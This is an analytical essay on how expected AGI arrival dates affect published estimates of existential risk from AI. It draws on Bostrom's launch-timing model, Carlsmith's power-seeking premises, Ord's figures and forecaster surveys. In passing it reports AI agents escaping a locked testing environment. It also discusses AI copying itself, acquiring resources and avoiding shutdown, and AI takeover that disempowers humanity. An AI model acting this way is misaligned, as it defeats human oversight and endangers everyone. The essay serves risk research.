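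Bostrom instead asks when launching superintelligence would be best for people alive now. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live, and a successful superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400 years by keeping everyone about as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only choice is between launching now and never, launching gives people more expected years of life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%.

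Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety improves. He assumes that each year of work removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk. At 10% a year, for example, a risk of 50% falls to 45% after one year and 40.5% after two. McAleese instead guesses that each year removes the same number of percentage points.

In the model, about 2.5% of people die during each year of delay. While the risk is high, a year of safety work saves more expected life than is lost to the delay. Each year of work removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, so the reduction shrinks as the risk falls, until waiting is no longer worthwhile. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when the risk is about 19%. If it starts at 20%, the best wait is only about eight months.

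These delays depend on what people value. The table gives the best waiting time when safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year:

| What people value | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years less, by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| The same, with life after AGI twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
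| The same, with each extra year of life worth somewhat less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The speed of safety progress matters at least as much. If the risk is 50% and progress removes only 1% of it each year, someone who values every year of life equally should launch immediately, because waiting barely lowers the risk. If progress removes 90% a year, they should wait 1.7 years, by which time most of the risk will be gone. The best wait is longest when the risk is high and progress is fairly slow.

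Bostrom doubts that safety would improve steadily. In a more detailed version of his model, it improves moderately until AGI exists, then very quickly for weeks or months because researchers can test the real system and use it to help them. Progress stays fast for about another year before slowing. The best plan is then often to reach AGI quickly and wait a few months or years before using it widely, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This assumes that people can safely contain an AGI while they test it. OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked testing environment in July 2026, so some of the danger may come before anyone decides to launch.

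Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's model leaves out future generations and the question of whether people consent to the gamble. He would want at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree first. He also doubts that most people would accept a substantial chance of everyone dying in return for a chance to live 1,000 years. Bostrom acknowledges that he left out future generations and says that his results don't by themselves support any policy.

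The best launch date is much later if the only aim is to avoid existential catastrophe, and the lives lost while waiting are left out. Suppose each year of waiting adds 0.08 percentage points of other existential risk, instead of taking 2.5% of people's lives. With the same assumptions about AI, a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is then after about 40 years, when the risk is below 1%.

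### When a pause goes wrong

Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. AI development could move to secret projects or less careful countries, and an exemption for national security could shift it to the military. Enforcing a pause could require an oppressive system of control, and a temporary ban could become permanent.

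He worries less about a leading company pausing while it is ahead, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government ban could last longer but brings more of these dangers, and an international ban has to be strict enough to prevent cheating without becoming tyrannical. These problems all come from how people cause a delay, so they are no reason to think AGI would be more dangerous if technical difficulty alone delayed it until 2045.

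### What belongs in an estimate of AI risk?

Hardware overhang, careless developers and unfamiliar methods all affect how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, so they belong in r(t). Asteroids and deaths from old age can be reasons to accept a risk from AI, but they don't belong in r(t) because they don't reduce that risk. Someone who agrees with Bostrom that the world should launch superintelligence at a 19% risk should still report a risk of 19%.

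Some dangers are harder to classify. A pandemic that someone engineers with AI's help counts as an AI catastrophe if the estimate includes misuse. A war that has nothing to do with AI doesn't count, but McAleese notes that it could make countries compete more recklessly to build AI, which would raise r(t). If some other disaster destroys civilization first, AI no longer can, so a long wait could slightly lower the estimate for AI while raising total risk.

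The slope of r(t) can also change direction. One Forethought author puts the chance of fewer than 20 people gaining control of nearly all the world's resources, assuming no AI takeover, at 24% in a 2027 scenario, 20% in a 2035 scenario and 25% in a 2045 scenario. A fast takeoff makes this more likely in the earliest scenario, and a greater chance of Chinese dominance makes it more likely in the latest. If AI enables such a seizure of power and it is permanent, it could count as an existential catastrophe, and the safest arrival date would be somewhere in the middle.

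For AI takeover alone, Forethought still thinks the risk is quite likely lower on longer timelines, even after accounting for the safety of current methods. This is a judgment, but it comes from people who took the arguments for an early arrival seriously.

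## How much can an earlier date raise an estimate?

Even if a later AGI would be safer, the difference might be too small to notice in a published estimate. A few forecasters have shown the numbers behind their totals, so we can change their dates, leave everything else alone and see how far the total moves.

If only the dates change, the deadline effect can raise an estimate no higher than the conditional risk. The estimate reaches that level when arrival before the deadline is certain. A forecaster who starts with a 50% chance of arrival can therefore at most double their estimate, and one who starts at 80% can raise it by at most a quarter.

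### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument in Carlsmith's 2021 report has six premises, all of which have to come true by 2070. His AI systems only need to beat the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, so they could arrive before AGI does. They also have to make plans and understand what gaining power would do for them. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

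| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
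| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Only the first premise is a forecast of when the systems arrive. If its probability rises to 100% and the others stay the same, the total is 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or 7.9%. By May 2022 Carlsmith's estimate was above 10%, so a change in the first premise can't explain the whole increase by itself.

The next table shows the effect of less extreme changes. The middle column keeps the conditional risk at 7.9%. The last column gives the conditional risk Carlsmith would need to reach 10%.

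| Chance of arrival by 2070 | Estimate if conditional risk stays at 7.9% | Conditional risk needed for an estimate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 5.1% | 15.4% |
| 80% | 6.3% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 7.1% | 11.1% |
| 100% | 7.9% | 10.0% |

If the chance of arrival went from 65% to 80%, which would be a large change in one year, the deadline effect would add 1.2 percentage points. That is about a quarter of the difference between 5.1% and 10%.

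Carlsmith wrote that he would probably add a percentage point or two for takeovers that don't fit all six premises, which would raise the ceiling slightly. With two extra points, his 2021 estimate is 7.1%, and dividing by 65% gives a ceiling of about 11%. He would still have needed to be more than 91% sure that the systems would arrive to reach 10%. Some of the extra scenarios also involve AI that falls short of his definition, so making premise one certain wouldn't make them more likely. His figures gave humanity about a 92% chance of avoiding catastrophe if the systems arrived, and in a 2023 essay he says that this was too confident.

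The later premises have the same 2070 deadline, so an earlier arrival also gives the systems more time to do a trillion dollars of damage and take over the world. Carlsmith's conditional risk could rise above 7.9% for this reason alone, though his report doesn't give enough detail to work out by how much.

Less preparation would matter most for the third premise. Carlsmith gave it only 40%, partly because he wasn't sure how hard it would be to make these systems safe in practice. He also said that 50 years is a long time to make progress on controlling what AI systems aim for. Someone who expects the systems in ten years can't count on that progress, so they should give the third premise a higher probability.

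Modest changes to several premises can nearly double the estimate. Suppose a reader of the report raises the chance of arrival from 65% to 80%, the third premise from 40% to 50% because there is less time for research, and the fifth from 40% to 50% because governments will be less ready to respond. The estimate becomes 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.65 × 0.50 × 0.95, or 9.9%. These changes are invented, and Carlsmith may have had quite different ones in mind.

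Carlsmith's estimates are too uncertain for a few percentage points to mean much. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the total ran from about 1% to about 40%. He also wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had been thinking about. The ceiling is still useful because it depends on how the premises' probabilities combine, not on whether 65% was the right number.

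### Ord's one in ten

In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord split the 10% risk from AI in *The Precipice* into two parts. He gave a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and an 80% chance that humanity would keep control of its future if they did. Multiplying the 50% by the remaining 20% chance that humanity would lose control gives his 10%.

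Ord's ceiling is therefore 20%. However early he comes to expect AGI, dates alone can't do more than double his estimate.

Ord's 50% was cautious. *The best way so far to explain AI risk* reprints the AI chapter of his book, which cites a 2016 survey of more than 300 machine learning researchers. On average, they gave a 50% chance that AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. If that date is right, the chance for the whole century should be above 50%. Had Ord used 75%, his risk estimate would have been 15%, without any new evidence about AI.

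By July 2026, Ord's dates were much earlier. He told Wiblin that his median for transformative AI was 2038, and he called its arrival the deadline for alignment. His 80% range ends 100 years from now, which leaves about a 10% chance of a later date. If we keep his old conditional risk of 20%, the estimate for the next century becomes 90% × 20%, or 18%. This calculation is rough, because transformative AI as Ord defines it isn't quite the same thing as AI more intelligent than humanity. But it does show that earlier dates can raise a century-long estimate only so much, since moving the median from around the end of the century to 2038 adds about eight points.

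Ord hasn't published that 18%, and his views on conditional risk may have changed. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, he said that none of his estimates had moved very far. He thought racing between companies had made AI more dangerous, government interest had made it safer, and the switch from game-playing agents to language models had mixed effects. He saw no clear direction in AI risk overall.

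A real rise could leave the published figure unchanged, though. Ord said in the same talk that he had rounded his numbers, usually to the nearest factor of ten. On that scale, 18% still rounds to one in ten, as does anything up to about 30%. In the book he warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low, a margin that would cover even a complete deadline effect.

The 20% also depends on preparation. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* notes that Ord's estimate assumes people will put serious effort into making AI safe, and argues that the risk would probably be far higher without it. Much of that effort was still to come in 2020, so 20% is too low if AGI arrives before the work is done. Raising the conditional risk to 25% and the chance of arrival to 90% would give 22.5%, which is above the 20% maximum from changing the date alone.

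### The same people, with and without a deadline

Carlsmith and Ord are only two people, but in 2021 Clarke and colleagues surveyed 75 researchers who had thought about existential risk from AI. They asked for the risk of a catastrophe at any time and the risk of one within 50 years. The average estimates were 23% and 12%, and the medians were 10% and 5%. By both measures, the 50-year estimate was about half the estimate with no time limit.

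About half of the risk these researchers saw therefore lay more than 50 years away. If they had become certain that AGI would arrive within 50 years, and nothing else had changed, their average 50-year estimate could have risen from 12% to at most 23%. Ord's figures allow a similar proportional increase.

In practice, the 50-year figure would probably stay below 23%. Clarke and colleagues counted AI takeovers, misuse of AI, and futures in which people survive but use AI so badly that civilization falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. That last kind of failure might take a long time to become permanent, so some of the risk could fall after the 50-year deadline even if AGI arrived early.

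The questionnaire may have pushed answers down. For the risk at any time, respondents chose from a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could make low answers seem normal. Any such bias should affect the comparison between the two averages less than the averages themselves. The same people gave both answers, so an unusually worried or unworried group would tend to move both averages in the same direction.

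### A rise that people can see coming

It can sometimes be reasonable to expect your own estimate to rise, even though knowing that you'll be more worried next year seems like a reason to be more worried now. Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, came up with an example, which Carlsmith retells in his 2023 essay.

You are in a boat on a river. You think there's an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, you'll pass a sign after a mile telling you so. If there is one, there's a 10% chance it's big enough to kill you. Your chance of dying is 80% × 10%, or 8%.

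You then travel a mile and see no sign, so you know that the waterfall is there and your chance of dying is now 10%. At the start you thought this 80% likely, but you would have been wrong to start at 10%, because there was also a 20% chance that you'd see the sign and your risk would drop to zero. The weighted average of the two possible later estimates is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 0%, which is the 8% you began with.

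This is purely a deadline effect. If you miss the sign, you learn that the danger is coming but nothing about its size. Someone who thinks AGI by 2070 is likely but not certain, and sees a small risk of it going wrong, is in much the same position. They should become slightly more worried with each year that AI progress doesn't stall.

However, a likely rise has to be small. Your estimate today should equal the average of the estimates you might hold later, so you can't think it more than 50% likely that your estimate will ever double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. On the river, your estimate has an 80% chance of rising by a quarter, which is the most this rule allows. An 80% chance of going from 8% to 16% would break the rule, because the average would be at least 12.8%, not 8%.

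So if you pass the place where the sign should have been and are 50% sure that you're going to die, the missing sign can't be the reason. Perhaps you can hear the water and it sounds bigger than you expected, or perhaps you never really believed the 10%. Carlsmith suspects that many people make this last mistake about AI, because a danger that sounds abstract from far away can feel very different close up.

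In Grace's other example, you plan a long car trip for 3 pm, with a 10% chance that it falls through. Your chance of having an accident today rises slightly as 3 pm approaches and nobody cancels. It then falls as you drive, because less of the journey is left. If AGI arrives and the first years go well, estimates of catastrophe should fall in the same way. How quickly depends on how long the dangerous period lasts, which is hard to know because of the lag between AGI's arrival and any catastrophe.

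### How steep is the slope?

The preparation effect has no ceiling like the one on the deadline effect, and few people have put numbers on how fast r(t) falls.

Lifland's 2022 forecast, posted as elifland, put the median arrival date at about 2050. To find the preparation effect, we can keep Lifland's conditional risks and move the arrival dates. The new chances in this table are invented, and put the median at about 2033:

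| AGI arrives | Conditional risk | Lifland's chance | Contribution | New chance | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | 1% | 0.65 | 0% | 0 |
| 2025 to 2030 | 60% | 8% | 4.80 | 40% | 24.00 |
| 2030 to 2040 | 55% | 28% | 15.40 | 35% | 19.25 |
| 2040 to 2060 | 50% | 25% | 12.50 | 15% | 7.50 |
| After 2060 | 45% | 38% | 17.10 | 10% | 4.50 |
| Total | | 100% | 50.45% | 100% | 55.25% |

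Bringing AGI forward by about 17 years raises the overall risk by just under five percentage points. The whole increase comes from having less time to prepare, because the overall risk counts catastrophes at any date.

The result is very different for an estimate with a deadline. If we count only the arrivals before 2040 in the same table, the risk rises from 20.85% to 43.25%, or more than 22 points. The chance of arrival by 2040 doubles, from 37% to 75%, while the average conditional risk for those arrivals rises by barely more than a point. Almost the whole rise is therefore deadline effect. In Lifland's figures, early AGI is only slightly more dangerous than late AGI, though a reader who saw only the two estimates for 2040 might conclude that it is far more dangerous.

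Lifland explained why the estimate changed so little with the date. Lifland divided the 50% chance of a good outcome among three kinds of future. In the first, which contributed 10 percentage points, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and AGI's arrival date hardly matters. In the second, which contributed 20, researchers solve alignment through hard technical work. More time would probably help them, but Lifland wasn't sure how much, since a later AGI might come with less time to study nearly human-level systems. The last 20 points came from futures in which governments and companies also slow AI down. Lifland wasn't certain that a later date would be better in these futures, because the leading developers by then might care less about alignment.

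McAleese's slope, which starts at 50% in 2022 and falls by one point a year, is much steeper. It gives a risk of 22% for an arrival in 2050 and 32% for one in 2040, so arriving ten years earlier adds ten points. To compare the two slopes fairly, we can apply McAleese's rate to the middle of each of Lifland's periods and treat arrivals after 2060 as safe, since on this guess the risk reaches zero in 2072. The total risk is then about 20% with Lifland's original dates and about 34% with the earlier ones. That increase of 14 points is roughly three times the increase under the other slope.

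The straight line is also a guess. McAleese guessed that diminishing returns, a growing field and more relevant experiments would roughly cancel out, and pointed out that progress has an average rate even if it's uneven. But the average doesn't help much in estimating progress in a particular decade. A field could average one point a year over 50 years and still make hardly any progress in the 2040s.

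McAleese wanted to compare AI with dangers such as asteroids, whose risks differ by factors of thousands, so a figure within a factor of ten was good enough for that, but it is too rough to show how much an earlier date raises an estimate. If the true rate is a third of a point a year, moving AGI from 2050 to 2040 adds about three points instead of ten, and three is close to what Lifland's figures imply. The two forecasters may not disagree, given how uncertain both said they were.

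Carlsmith's 7.9% assumed that an earlier date made AI no more dangerous, and we can use these slopes to relax that assumption. Suppose that his chance of arrival by 2070 rose to 80% and that the typical arrival date moved ten years earlier, about as far as Cotra's median did between 2020 and 2022. On Lifland's slope, ten years raises the conditional risk by about a twentieth of its previous value, and Carlsmith's estimate becomes 6.7%. On McAleese's steeper slope, the conditional risk rises by nearly half, as it does between 22% and 32%, and the estimate becomes 9.2%, still short of 10%. Using two people's guesses to adjust a third person's estimate is crude, but it suggests that earlier dates alone would not have raised Carlsmith's estimate to 10%.

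### What a late arrival would mean

Reweighting Lifland's table assumes that the risk given each arrival date stays the same when the probabilities of those dates change. Kokotajlo, commenting on elifland's thread, gave a reason to doubt this. He already expected AGI very soon, and had previously said that people would probably be OK if forecasters who expected it later, such as Cotra, were right. But when he had to estimate the risk if AGI arrived in about 20 years, his answer was higher than he expected.

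The two answers are consistent, because AGI can arrive late without being hard to build. Kokotajlo thought building it was easier than Cotra did, so if it hadn't arrived by 2042, something strange had probably stopped it. In his example, a frightening accident in 2025 leads to a 15-year ban on AI, until North Korea builds AGI using the hardware overhang.

We therefore can't work out from a forecaster's risk estimates for different arrival dates what their overall estimate would be if they held someone else's dates. Kokotajlo said that with Cotra's timeline his overall estimate would be below 50%. That comparison is closer to the question of how much people's estimates rise when their expected dates move. He also said he was fairly confident that the risk was very high if AGI came soon, but very unsure about the risk if it came late. The slope is the difference between those two risks, so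 it is at least as uncertain as the risk if AGI comes late.

The Forethought author's newer figures for the risk of a small group of people seizing power barely change with AGI's arrival date. For takeover by AI itself, the guesses by Lifland and McAleese remain useful mainly as a range. By those guesses, bringing AGI forward by a decade might add three to ten percentage points to the conditional risk.

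### Ten-year estimates

The deadlines in these estimates have also changed. Carlsmith chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to find out whether he was right. Ord's estimate covered a century. According to Ord's chapter in *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, both those who played down the risk and those who urged caution agreed in 2020 that AGI was decades away, so an estimate for the next ten years would have seemed irrelevant.

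Cotra's 2020 report gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2036. Multiplying that by Carlsmith's conditional risk of 7.9% gives a catastrophe risk of only about 1.2% by 2036.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Hubinger, who still works there, agreed that the belief was sincere. He put the chance of AI killing all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (Fortune, 2026). The same year, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%.

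Shlegeris's and Hubinger's estimates may be closer than they look, because people could survive a takeover. Shlegeris said he mostly agreed with Greenblatt's estimates of what would follow one, which include about a 25% chance of human extinction. Multiplying 35% by 25% gives about 9%, close to Hubinger's lower bound. The comparison isn't exact, because Greenblatt counted extinction up to 300 years after the takeover.

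Each man's figure gives only a minimum for his conditional risk. Shlegeris must think that if AI capable of a takeover arrives within ten years, the chance that it does take over is at least 35%. If he thought arrival in that time was only 50% likely, he would have to put that chance at 70%. Hubinger's minimum is 10%, and his conditional risk would be 20% if he thought arrival was 50% likely.

Even Hubinger's minimum is higher than the conditional risk of 7.9% in Carlsmith's 2021 report, though Hubinger was estimating the chance that everyone dies, a narrower outcome than humanity permanently losing power. A reader who accepted Carlsmith's old premises and became certain that AGI would arrive by 2036 still wouldn't reach Hubinger's minimum. Dates alone therefore can't explain the difference between the two estimates. This isn't evidence that anyone changed their mind, since the two men may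 always have disagreed.

A change in dates has a much bigger proportional effect on a ten-year estimate than on one for a century. In 2020 Ord gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within 100 years, or 5% a decade if spread evenly. With his conditional risk of 20%, the risk for the next ten years would have been about 1%. His 2026 median is 12 years away, which puts the chance of arrival within ten years a little under 50% and, at the same conditional risk, the ten-year risk a little under 10%. The change in dates alone would have raised his ten-year estimate nearly tenfold, and his estimate for a century from 10% to 18%.

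A distant deadline no longer makes much difference to the estimates of people with short timelines. Kokotajlo gives only a 10% chance to AGI arriving after 2050, so his estimate of catastrophe by 2070 would be almost the same as his estimate with no deadline. An estimate with an earlier deadline would also show how soon he expects the danger.

This change can be hard to see when estimates are listed without the periods they cover. Ord's 2020 estimate of one in ten and Hubinger's 2026 estimate of "greater than 10 percent" look similar, but Hubinger's covers a period one-tenth as long.

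Ten-year estimates also rise as time passes, because the ten-year window moves forward. Suppose a forecaster has believed since 2020 that transformative AI has a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 35% chance by 2036, as Cotra did in 2022, and has always put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it arrives. The forecaster's ten-year estimate would have been 3% in 2020. In 2026 it would be between 6% and 7%, allowing for the small chance that AI would have arrived already. The estimate would have roughly doubled with no change in the forecaster's timeline.

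## Do people who expect AGI sooner report higher risk?

If shorter timelines raise risk estimates, people who expect AGI soon should tend to report higher risk than people who expect it later. Several surveys and forecasting projects have asked the same people about both timing and risk. Some found a link, but people who agree on the date can still disagree widely about the risk.

### Carlsmith's reviewers

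Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, asked a range of people to review his 2021 report. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains 12 of the reviews, most of which gave a probability for each of his premises. In this table, "arrival" is his first premise, that the dangerous kind of system becomes possible and affordable by 2070. The last column divides the total by the probability of arrival.

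| Reviewer | Arrival by 2070 | Total risk by 2070 | Risk if the systems arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99% | under 0.001% | about 0.001% or less |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 2% | 2% |
| Nate Soares | 85% | over 77% | over 90% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 65% | 84% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 12% | 16% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 0.00002% | 0.00003% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 30% | 46% |
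| Neel Nanda | 65% | 9% | 14% |
| Carlsmith, for comparison | 65% | 5% | 8% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 3.5% | 6% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 0.4% | 1% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 0.5% | 2% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 2% | 20% |

The highest chance of arrival is about ten times the lowest. The highest total is nearly four million times the lowest.

Kokotajlo and Thorstad, a philosopher, almost agree about arrival, and most of the difference between their total risk estimates comes from two later premises. Kokotajlo gave 75% to the premise that safe systems would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to use, while Thorstad gave it 0.1%. If AI systems did seek power and cause enormous damage, Kokotajlo gave a 95% chance that they would disempower practically everyone, and Thorstad gave 0.5%. Those two disagreements alone separate their totals by a factor of more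 than 100,000.

If all 12 reviewers became certain that the systems would arrive by 2070 and changed nothing else, their totals would match the last column, where the range is just as wide. But the date matters a lot for some of them. Wallace's total would rise from 2% to 20%, which is higher than Levinstein's or Nanda's figure.

The two answers may still be related. A rank correlation measures how closely the orders of two lists match, from 1 if they are identical to around 0 if they are unrelated. For the 12 reviewers, the rank correlation between arrival and total risk is about 0.15. It rises to about 0.9 without Thorstad and the two anonymous reviewers, who all thought arrival likely but put the total risk at 2% or less. There's no good reason to leave those three out, but the size of the change shows that 12 people are too few to settle much.

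Part of any link between shorter timelines and higher total risk is arithmetic, because the total includes the chance that AGI arrives. But Soares and Kokotajlo, who were among the most confident that it would arrive, also gave by far the highest risks conditional on its arrival. Apart from timelines, one reason was that both expected civilization to respond badly even to clear warnings. At the other end of the range, Aschenbrenner thought people could correct misbehaving AI fairly easily, and that any systems they failed to correct might have values only slightly different from ours, or even better ones.

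The format may also have affected the totals. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. He and Soares worried that a long chain of premises pushes people towards low answers, since it's easy to forget that each probability should assume the earlier premises are true. The reviews also date from different times, as Carlsmith added Lifland's in October 2022 and Levinstein's in July 2023.

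### Superforecasters on the same premises

Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within a year or two. Carlsmith later added reviews from 21 of them, which the forecasting company Good Judgment had collected.

Working alone in September 2022, they gave chances of arrival from 5% to about 92%. The seven who put arrival below 50% all put the total risk at 0.5% or less. Another seven put arrival at 85% or more. Of these, three put the total risk at 7.7%, 12% and 15%, three put it at 0.1% or 0.2%, and one gave an answer that could mean either 20% or almost nothing. Everyone who clearly saw a high risk also thought arrival likely, but many who thought arrival likely saw hardly any risk.

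The superforecasters then discussed the questions as a team, others joined them, and they could all revise their answers in May 2023. Their final medians were 80% for arrival and 1% for the total risk, so they were more confident of arrival than Carlsmith, but their risk estimate was a fifth of his. They gave a 25% chance that the systems would do over a trillion dollars of damage, compared with his 65%, and a 5% chance that this would grow until humanity had permanently lost power, compared with his 40%. They put the chance that such a loss would be an existential catastrophe at 40%. Carlsmith regards that as largely a philosophical question and was less inclined to defer to them on it.

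When the superforecasters first answered alone, their median estimates were 67.5% for arrival and 0.3% for the total risk. If only the chance of arrival had changed, 0.3% would have become less than 0.4%, so different dates can't explain most of the difference between the two medians for total risk. The group had changed in the meantime, so the difference doesn't show that any individual forecaster became more worried.

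The same project asked about AGI. The superforecasters gave it a 40% chance of arriving by 2070, much lower than the chance they gave Carlsmith's systems. If AGI did arrive by then, they put the chance of an existential catastrophe from losing control of it by 2200 at 6%.

### Fifty-nine AI safety leaders

In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in work on existential risk, surveyed the people due to attend. Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers publicly. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Some respondents said they would have given earlier dates for computer-based jobs alone. The median respondent expected AGI by 2033 and put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25%.

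People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in dates account for about 6% (0.25²) of the variation in risk estimates. If there were no link, a correlation at least this strong would still appear about 6% of the time in a sample of 59 people, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

Dates may make a substantial difference even though the correlation is weak. Half of the respondents gave dates between 2031 and 2036, and nobody gave one later than 2045. A rough calculation from the spread of the answers suggests that each year earlier went with about 1.5 percentage points more risk, which is steeper than McAleese's guess of one point a year. The correlation is low because people who gave similar dates gave very different risks. If the dates had been twice as spread out, with the same slope and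 the same scatter around it, the correlation would have been about −0.46. But the sample is so small that the true slope could easily be anywhere from zero to three points a year.

The deadline effect probably contributes little here, because everyone expected AGI long before 2100. If the link is real, it must come mostly from the preparation effect or from something else that leads the same people to expect AGI sooner and consider it riskier.

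The respondents were also a selected group. One commenter on the results thought the people at the summit represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Another pointed out that people who think AGI is very far away have less reason to go into AI safety.

This kind of selection could hide a real link. Someone who expects AGI in 2031 may join the field even if they put the risk at 10%, because the work seems urgent. Someone who expects it in 2045 may join only if they think the risk is much higher. Among people who joined, those who expect AGI later would then tend to give higher risk estimates, which would partly cancel out any tendency for those who expect it sooner to do so.

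The respondents also meant different things by disempowerment. Some didn't count a future in which AI was in charge but human values still had a lot of influence. Differences like this add to the scatter in risk estimates, regardless of when respondents expect AGI.

### The forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so for distant questions the organizers rewarded people for predicting the other forecasters' answers. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

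The superforecasters expected AGI late. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that they gave only a 13% chance that AI able to cheaply replace all human labour, or to change the world as profoundly, would arrive by 2070.

After the tournament, the institute asked the participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. This table gives the median chance of extinction among those who replied:

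| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The experts' estimate of the risk by 2100 was about nine times the superforecasters'. When both groups assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, the experts' estimate was still six times as high. The assumption therefore closes only a small part of the gap when measured as a ratio, and in percentage points the gap widens from about two to five.

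The gap narrows by different amounts depending on the kind of AI people assume will arrive. When the institute asked about AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year, the experts' median was 3% and the superforecasters' was 1%, so the ratio between them fell to three. Only about 20 experts answered these questions, so a few different answers could easily have changed their median.

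Superforecasters also more than quadrupled their estimate, and experts tripled theirs, once they assumed AGI would arrive before the deadline. Much of this is probably the deadline effect. The question didn't ask them to compare an arrival in 2035 with one in 2065, so their answers don't show how much they thought preparation mattered.

### Eight weeks of argument

The two sides of the tournament may have disagreed only because they hadn't heard each other's best arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up in April and May 2023 that gave them a much better chance to hear those arguments. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read background material, debated online and held video calls in pairs, where each had to summarize the other's views.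 The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

During the project, the worried group's median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The project counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years as an existential catastrophe, which leaves out many futures in which people survive but permanently lose power.

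How far the groups disagreed about dates depended on the question:

| Question | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI better than people at over 95% of economically important mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Chance that the world economy grows over 15% in a single year by 2070 | 43% | 2% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The groups could have given their 90% and 88% estimates while expecting very different dates, such as 2040 and 2090. But the sceptics expected a very long gap between AI that outperforms people at most mental work and AI that runs the world. They thought some important tasks would still need people, robots would lag behind software, and society might choose not to use the most powerful systems widely. They gave a median 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, compared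 with 4% in the worried group.

These different expectations matter more when the deadline is later and the list of bad outcomes is longer. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a broader set of outcomes that also included AI causing the population to halve or human well-being to collapse. For this set, the groups disagreed more about when an outcome might happen than about whether one would. The worried group gave a 40% chance of at least one within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. The worried group put 35% on the period before 2100, while the sceptics put only 7.6% on that period, 12% on the following century and 20% on the centuries after that.

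Even if the worried group and the sceptics agreed that growth would be fast, they would still be far apart on the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100. If the economy grew by over 15% in a year before 2070, the median estimate would be 26% in the worried group and 0.5% among the sceptics. That is a ratio of about 50 to one, compared with 250 to one when the project began. Ten participants said such growth would raise their estimate, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some of those who would lower their estimate argued that if very powerful AI was producing that much growth, people must have learned to control it.

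The participants and researchers also came up with about 250 ideas for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the groups closer together, and they made forecasts on the most promising. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organization would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to about 21.5, or by around 5%.

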